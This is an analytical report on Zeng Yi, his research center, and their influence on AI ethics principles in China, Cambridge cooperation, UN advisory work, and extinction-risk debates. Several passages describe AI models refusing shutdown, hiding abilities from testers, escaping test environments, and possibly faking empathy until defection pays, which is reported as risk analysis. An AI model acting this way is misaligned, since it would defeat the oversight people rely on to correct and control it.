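The center also lists several online tools among its projects. People who run an AI project or sell an AI product can submit it to AI Governance Online, which produces an automated report on its technical, ethical and social risks, with suggestions and similar cases. The center doesn't explain how the tool reaches its judgments, so it is hard to know how far to trust a favorable report, especially since a developer might well get one by describing a product too generously.

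The AI for SDGs Think Tank collects and rates AI projects that help or hinder the Sustainable Development Goals. The AI Carbon Efficiency Observatory draws on published research and AI projects to assess whether an application of AI is worthwhile in terms of carbon. This question is useful because a model that saves fuel in shipping also uses electricity in training, but the center's description gives no formula or results.

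There is some evidence that two of the three tools were in use. Both editions of the AGILE Index used AI Governance Online's collection of incidents, the 2025 edition with data as of March 2025. The 2024 edition also used the Think Tank's cases, 43% of which came from the United States. The 2025 edition dropped the indicator based on those cases and counted only research papers on AI and the goals. This may have been a choice of method, or the Think Tank's collection may have stopped growing. It is unclear whether any of the three tools still works, and there is the least evidence about the carbon observatory.

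### The Cambridge collaboration

ChinUK, the partnership Zeng and Price launched in 2019, was mainly a way for researchers in China and Britain to talk to each other. The center and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre held three workshops on AI ethics across cultures between 2019 and 2022, with support from Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh.

The main statement of the thinking behind this work is *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and colleagues, including Zeng. The paper focuses on East Asia on one side and Europe and North America on the other. It argues that mistrust between these regions owes more to misunderstanding, and less to real disagreement about values, than people often suppose. It also argues that cooperation doesn't require agreement on everything, and that people can sometimes agree on a practical rule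 for different reasons. For example, two governments might both want a medical AI tested before hospitals use it, one to protect patients' rights and the other to protect public order.

They recommended translating important documents, exchanging researchers and developing joint research agendas, which suited a small academic partnership. These steps are cheap and probably useful, but they would do much less about conflicts of interest. Two governments that understand each other perfectly may still compete over advanced chips or military AI, and may distrust each other because they understand what the other wants.

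### Symbiosis and its critics

Zeng's idea of symbiosis would be a hard test for this kind of cooperation, because it challenges the aim, common to many AI principles, of "human-centred" AI that serves human interests and stays under human control. The Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI, which the center had published on its website by March 2023, start from the claim that AI "will make life take a variety of forms". They conclude that the human-centred vision needs refining soon, to prepare for a society that includes such forms of life. This extends the 2018 LAIP paper's recommendation to replace "human-centered" principles with "harmonious" ones.

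There are two independent arguments here. The moral argument is that if some AI systems come to be alive in a sense that matters, principles that consider only people will leave out someone whose interests count. The second argument is about safety. In a briefing to the UN Security Council that MIRI quotes, Zeng warned that people haven't given superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". If people can't be sure of controlling such a system, it would be better for it to have some reason to treat them well, and a relationship that benefits both sides might provide one.

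The moral argument needs evidence that AI systems have, or will have, interests. A model's ability to talk about feelings doesn't settle this, since it can learn to do so from human writing. Without such evidence, the argument could still justify preparing for the possibility.

The most serious objection to the safety argument is that symbiosis usually lasts because both partners need each other, as bees and flowers do. A superintelligence might need people at first, to run power stations and build machines, but it could later do these jobs itself. People's kindness would then give it no practical reason to protect them. It would have to care about people for their own sake, which is hard to ensure. Granting AI systems a claim to continued existence could also make people slower to shut down a dangerous one. Someone could therefore accept symbiosis as a distant ideal and still insist on human-centred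 rules for now.

Zeng's later work on superalignment partly answers this objection. In *Redefining Superalignment* (2025), Zeng and colleagues describe the goal as "co-alignment" between people and AI in a sustainable symbiotic society. They propose external oversight, in which automated checks find and correct bad behaviour and people make the final decisions. They also propose an internal safeguard, which would give the AI an understanding of itself and others, including empathy, so that it considers human well-being without being told to. People and AI would then adjust to each other through repeated interaction.

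The internal safeguard is meant to give the system a concern for people that mutual benefit can't guarantee. It is much harder to check, because a system that had only learned to imitate empathy might behave the same way until it had something to gain by stopping. The external safeguard covers some of that risk, but only as long as people can understand what the system is doing and can still overrule it. The proposal leaves the final decision to people, so it keeps much of the human-centred approach that the symbiosis principles were meant to revise.

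## What have the center and Zeng contributed to AI policy in China and abroad?

Zeng has drafted AI principles, sat on official committees and given speeches to governments. The drafting is the easiest to assess, because drafts can be compared with later texts. A committee seat shows that officials wanted his advice, but it seldom shows what he said or whether they followed it. The center played little visible part in this work. Its website carries several of the texts, but other bodies issued the important ones, and Zeng usually took part as an individual expert or as a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

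### The Beijing AI Principles

The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* came out on 25 May 2019, with Zeng as lead drafter. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, where he ran a separate ethics center, led the release. Tsinghua University, Peking University, CASIA and an industry alliance were among those that endorsed the text the same day. (The American think tank New America dates the release to 28 May in New America's *Translation* (2019), an annotated English version of the later national principles.)

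There are 15 principles: seven on research and development, three on use and five on governance. Many, such as those on respecting privacy and reducing bias, would fit into almost any code, but others are more specific. Under the principles, users should know enough about a system to operate it as its designers intended, and people should be able to withdraw their data if something unexpected happens. Developers should be cautious about promoting applications that could have a huge effect on jobs.

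Some of the text clearly reflects Zeng's own interests. It offers "Optimizing Symbiosis" as a philosophy for international cooperation and calls for governance to match the state of AI's development, later the idea behind the AGILE Index. The last principle, on long-term planning, covers a subject that Linking AI Principles had found missing from most codes. It encourages continuous research on the risks of AGI, superintelligence and "augmented intelligence", which usually means AI that extends human abilities, and calls for "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial to society and nature.

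The clause doesn't specify who should do this research, what a strategic design is, or what to do if the research reveals an unacceptable danger. Still, it put superintelligence into a document that China's leading universities endorsed more than three years before ChatGPT was released.

Another clause calls for more detailed guidelines for particular fields. *AI for Children: Beijing Principles* followed in 2020, and Zeng also led its drafting, according to his profile at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Separate rules for children make sense because the 2019 text relies on users giving informed consent and understanding what they are using, and a six-year-old can't be expected to do either.

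### From the city to the national government

China's Ministry of Science and Technology set up an expert committee on AI governance in March 2019, with Zeng as one of seven members. The committee issued eight national principles for "responsible AI" on 17 June. The Cambridge profile calls Zeng one of the main drafters, which is probably fair, though there may have been several others. According to the introduction to the Chinese text, the committee collected suggestions online, held repeated expert discussions and consulted widely. According to New America, the investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations.

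On future AI, the Beijing text and the national principles both call for continued research into potential risks and for AI to always be beneficial. But the national version drops the terms AGI and superintelligence, referring only to "more advanced" AI, and says AI should benefit humankind rather than "society and nature." The basic idea survived, but the ministry committed to less, since research on the next generation of chatbots could satisfy the national version.

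The national committee did not necessarily copy the Beijing principles, as the shared wording could have originated in either text. The two releases were only 23 days apart, and the science minister had already said in May that the committee was drafting its own text. Zeng was presumably working on both at once.

In September 2021, the committee published the *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI*, meant to set out the 2019 principles in more detail. The norms contain six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for individuals and organisations that manage, develop, supply or use AI. They are still guidance rather than law.

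The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which the Chinese government published in October 2023 as its position on international rules, is a clearer sign of lasting influence. It repeats several phrases from the national principles almost word for word. Both texts make the common well-being of humanity the goal of AI and call for systems that people can audit, supervise, trace and trust. They condemn the theft, alteration and leaking of personal information in nearly the same terms, and list the same stages at which bias can enter a product, from collecting data to using the finished system.

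This shows that the committee's language lasted for at least four years and reached the foreign ministry, but not that Zeng wrote those phrases. The 2023 initiative omits the wording closest to his own ideas. The first national principle, "harmony and friendliness", called for harmony between people and machines, much as his Harmonious AI Principles had in 2018. The initiative instead begins with a commitment to "people-centred" AI, the approach that Zeng wanted to revise. Even the earlier use of "harmony" may have had little to do with him, since Chinese officials had been using the word for years.

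Other Chinese researchers did not credit the center either. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) attributes the Beijing principles to the Beijing Academy and the national ones to the ministry and its committee. It also describes an analysis of more than 20 sets of AI principles by researchers from the Beijing Academy. This sounds very much like *Linking AI Principles*, although that paper lists CASIA as its authors' affiliation. Co-author Tiejun Huang sat on the national committee with Zeng, so he was in a good position to know who had done what.

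### What the Chinese committees can decide

The committee that wrote the national principles is an advisory body. Its chairman, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, said the ministry had created it to research policy recommendations and find areas for international cooperation. The committee can propose norms, and the ministry can give them authority, but the committee has no evident power to license an AI system or fine a company.

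According to his list of roles on BrainCog, Zeng has also sat since 2020 on the board of the AI committee within the National Committee on Science and Technology Ethics. The national committee guides and coordinates ethics policy for research across the country. Under China's 2023 rules, universities, institutes and companies that carry out research normally set up their own committees to review individual projects. Members of the national body can therefore help shape the rules, but they seldom vote on particular experiments.

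Zeng has chaired the Chinese Academy of Sciences' ethics committee for information technology and AI since 2021. This role could have more practical effect, because the academy runs the institutes whose work the committee discusses. But there is no known case of the committee stopping or changing a project, so its power is unclear.

All three posts are on the scientific side of Chinese policy. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has led work on the binding rules for recommendation algorithms and generative AI. Zeng may well have advised on those rules informally, but none of his listed posts is with the regulator.

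### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The regulator also guided the drafting of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has issued a version every year since 2024. Each version sorts AI risks into categories and matches them with technical and administrative measures. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the previous version called for a system for assessing AI safety when the science of measuring it was still immature in China and elsewhere.

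The new framework warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that people may fail to anticipate or control where this leads. It also describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of test environments into real systems.

These are close to Zeng's concerns, but there is no good evidence that he or his organisations helped write them. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official news agency's release notice, names two contributors, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical center of the internet regulator. Neither is one of Zeng's organisations. The notice also mentions other institutes and companies without naming them, so CASIA, the center or Beijing-AISI could have taken part. The acknowledgements at the end of the framework are the place to check.

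A 2026 speech by President Xi Jinping is a more obvious source for part of the wording. In the speech, quoted by MIRI, Xi called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent AI from escaping control. The framework's principle on loss of control lists the same four measures in the same order. Xi's advisers may have listened to scientists such as Zeng, but this passage could have come straight from the speech.

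### UNESCO, the WHO and the UN

Zeng has had three main advisory roles in the UN system.

| Body | Zeng's role | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | Expert group on AI ethics from 2020, and on implementation from 2022 | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, adopted November 2021 |
| World Health Organization | Expert group on AI in health from 2019 | Guidance on ethics and governance, June 2021 |
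| United Nations | Member of the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI | Final report, September 2024 |

The UNESCO recommendation probably reached the most governments. Zeng's group of experts prepared the first draft, which UNESCO's member states then negotiated and adopted. States can ignore the recommendation without breaking international law because it isn't a treaty. The health guidance is also advisory. Its six principles include protecting human autonomy and making sure somebody is responsible when a medical AI system fails.

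The UN advisory body had a more concrete result. It recommended an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue between governments, and the General Assembly agreed to create both in August 2025. But Zeng was one of roughly forty members, and the report was a collective work, as were the UNESCO and WHO texts. Unless the groups publish their drafts and minutes, outsiders cannot attribute a given recommendation to him, and giving him either full credit or none would be unfair.

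Zeng's role is more visible at the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, where he has co-chaired the AI committee since 2024. The conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* lists Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge first among its contributors, who also include people from Alibaba Cloud and the state telecommunications research academy. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that an expert committee of the conference had proposed a framework centred on the UN, apparently in this document. Zeng had argued for such a framework in his 2024 essay, so on this point at least, his position matches the committee's.

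### Military AI and the Security Council

Zeng's Defense AI and Arms Control Network starts from the view that military AI already exists and is to some extent unavoidable. Its draft principles warn that such systems could lower the threshold for war. This might happen, for example, because a government that can send machines instead of soldiers has less to lose by attacking. The network asks for restraint at every stage from design to deployment.

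The principles came out as a "draft for comments". No final version is known, and there is no evidence that any army adopted them. The network accepts that some weapons are unavoidable, which makes its proposals easier for governments to discuss but leaves the hardest question, which weapons those are, to each army.

Zeng raised the subject again on 18 July 2023, when the UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI. Britain chaired the meeting, and Zeng and Jack Clark of Anthropic were among the invited speakers. Zeng called for effective human control over all weapons that use AI and suggested that the council consider a working group on AI for peace and security. His warning that superintelligence might have no reason to protect people also came from this briefing.

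The speech produced no binding decision, which is normal for a briefing by an outside expert. But Zeng used it to warn the five permanent members about the danger of extinction. Because the warning came from a Chinese scientist at a meeting chaired by a Western government, it was harder to dismiss as a concern peculiar to American technology companies.

### Did the principles have any effect?

There is good reason to be sceptical of the principles, which carry no penalties. AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an entry in an American archive of AI policy, describes the national principles as "aspirational". A government can easily publish such a text and gain a reputation for responsibility, whether or not the text changes what companies or the police do.

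The makeup of the national committee adds to these doubts. One of its seven members came from Megvii, a company known for facial recognition. In October 2019, less than four months after the principles appeared, the United States put Megvii on a trade blacklist, alleging that its technology had played a part in the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The company objected. The principles covered fairness and privacy but gave outsiders no way to investigate the allegation.

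Defenders can reply that voluntary rules often come before binding ones. When the national principles appeared, *New principles in place for future AI growth* (Zhang, 2019), a report in the state-run *China Daily*, presented them as a framework for scientists and lawmakers. The 2023 initiative reused their language, and Xinhua describes the safety frameworks as a way to carry out that initiative. A voluntary document can also have some force in practice. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng calls the latest framework a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies, even though it isn't mandatory.

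This reply is convincing evidence that the principles influenced wording, but much less convincing evidence that they changed behaviour. No company is known to have redesigned a product because of them, and no regulator is known to have relied on them in a decision. Governments also reuse approved phrases because it is safe to do so, and China might have passed much the same laws without the 2019 texts.

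The argument about keeping channels open is stronger. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh have worked together since before 2020, even as relations between China and the West worsened. In November 2025 they launched AIR Net with a joint statement, the Liu Chao Lab reported.

The value of such contacts is hard to measure because they would be most useful in a crisis, when each side needs someone on the other whom it already trusts. Zeng also isn't the only channel. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as the counterpart of the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, according to a June paper by the Carnegie Endowment. The association is a more natural partner for foreign governments, though independent researchers may still find it easier to talk to Zeng.

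### Extinction and the official view

On 4 July 2026, Zeng, by then a professor at Renmin University, told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the risk of AI replacing people and causing human extinction had always existed. 观察者网 quotes him as explaining that people had not yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses. He had given the Security Council nearly the same reason three years earlier.

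Official opinion sounds calmer. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged in late 2025 that AGI could escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

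The gap is smaller than these statements suggest. Xi has called for measures to "forestall loss of control", and under the 2026 framework, AI should remain under human control at all times. Zeng also told the forum that people have a responsibility to control AI and that it should be a tool that assists them. These remarks were much closer to the government's people-centred language than to his own principles on symbiosis with "living AI".

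The framework and Zeng differ mainly on how far people can rely on control. The framework puts innovation first and treats risk as something to manage with monitoring, testing and rules. Zeng said that nobody would ever build an AI that was mathematically certain to be safe, and concluded that people should never use AI to make decisions for them.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the premise alone. No bridge or medicine is perfectly safe, but people use both when the risk is small enough. Human decisions also go wrong, so an imperfect machine may be the better option for a routine choice, such as which emails to treat as spam. Zeng's rule makes far more sense where a mistake could be irreversible, such as launching a nuclear weapon. It also makes sense for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Zeng singled them out as the place where a loss of control could begin. A small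 chance of failure in each decision adds up across millions of agents, and a person who has stopped checking may not notice a failure until it is too late to intervene.
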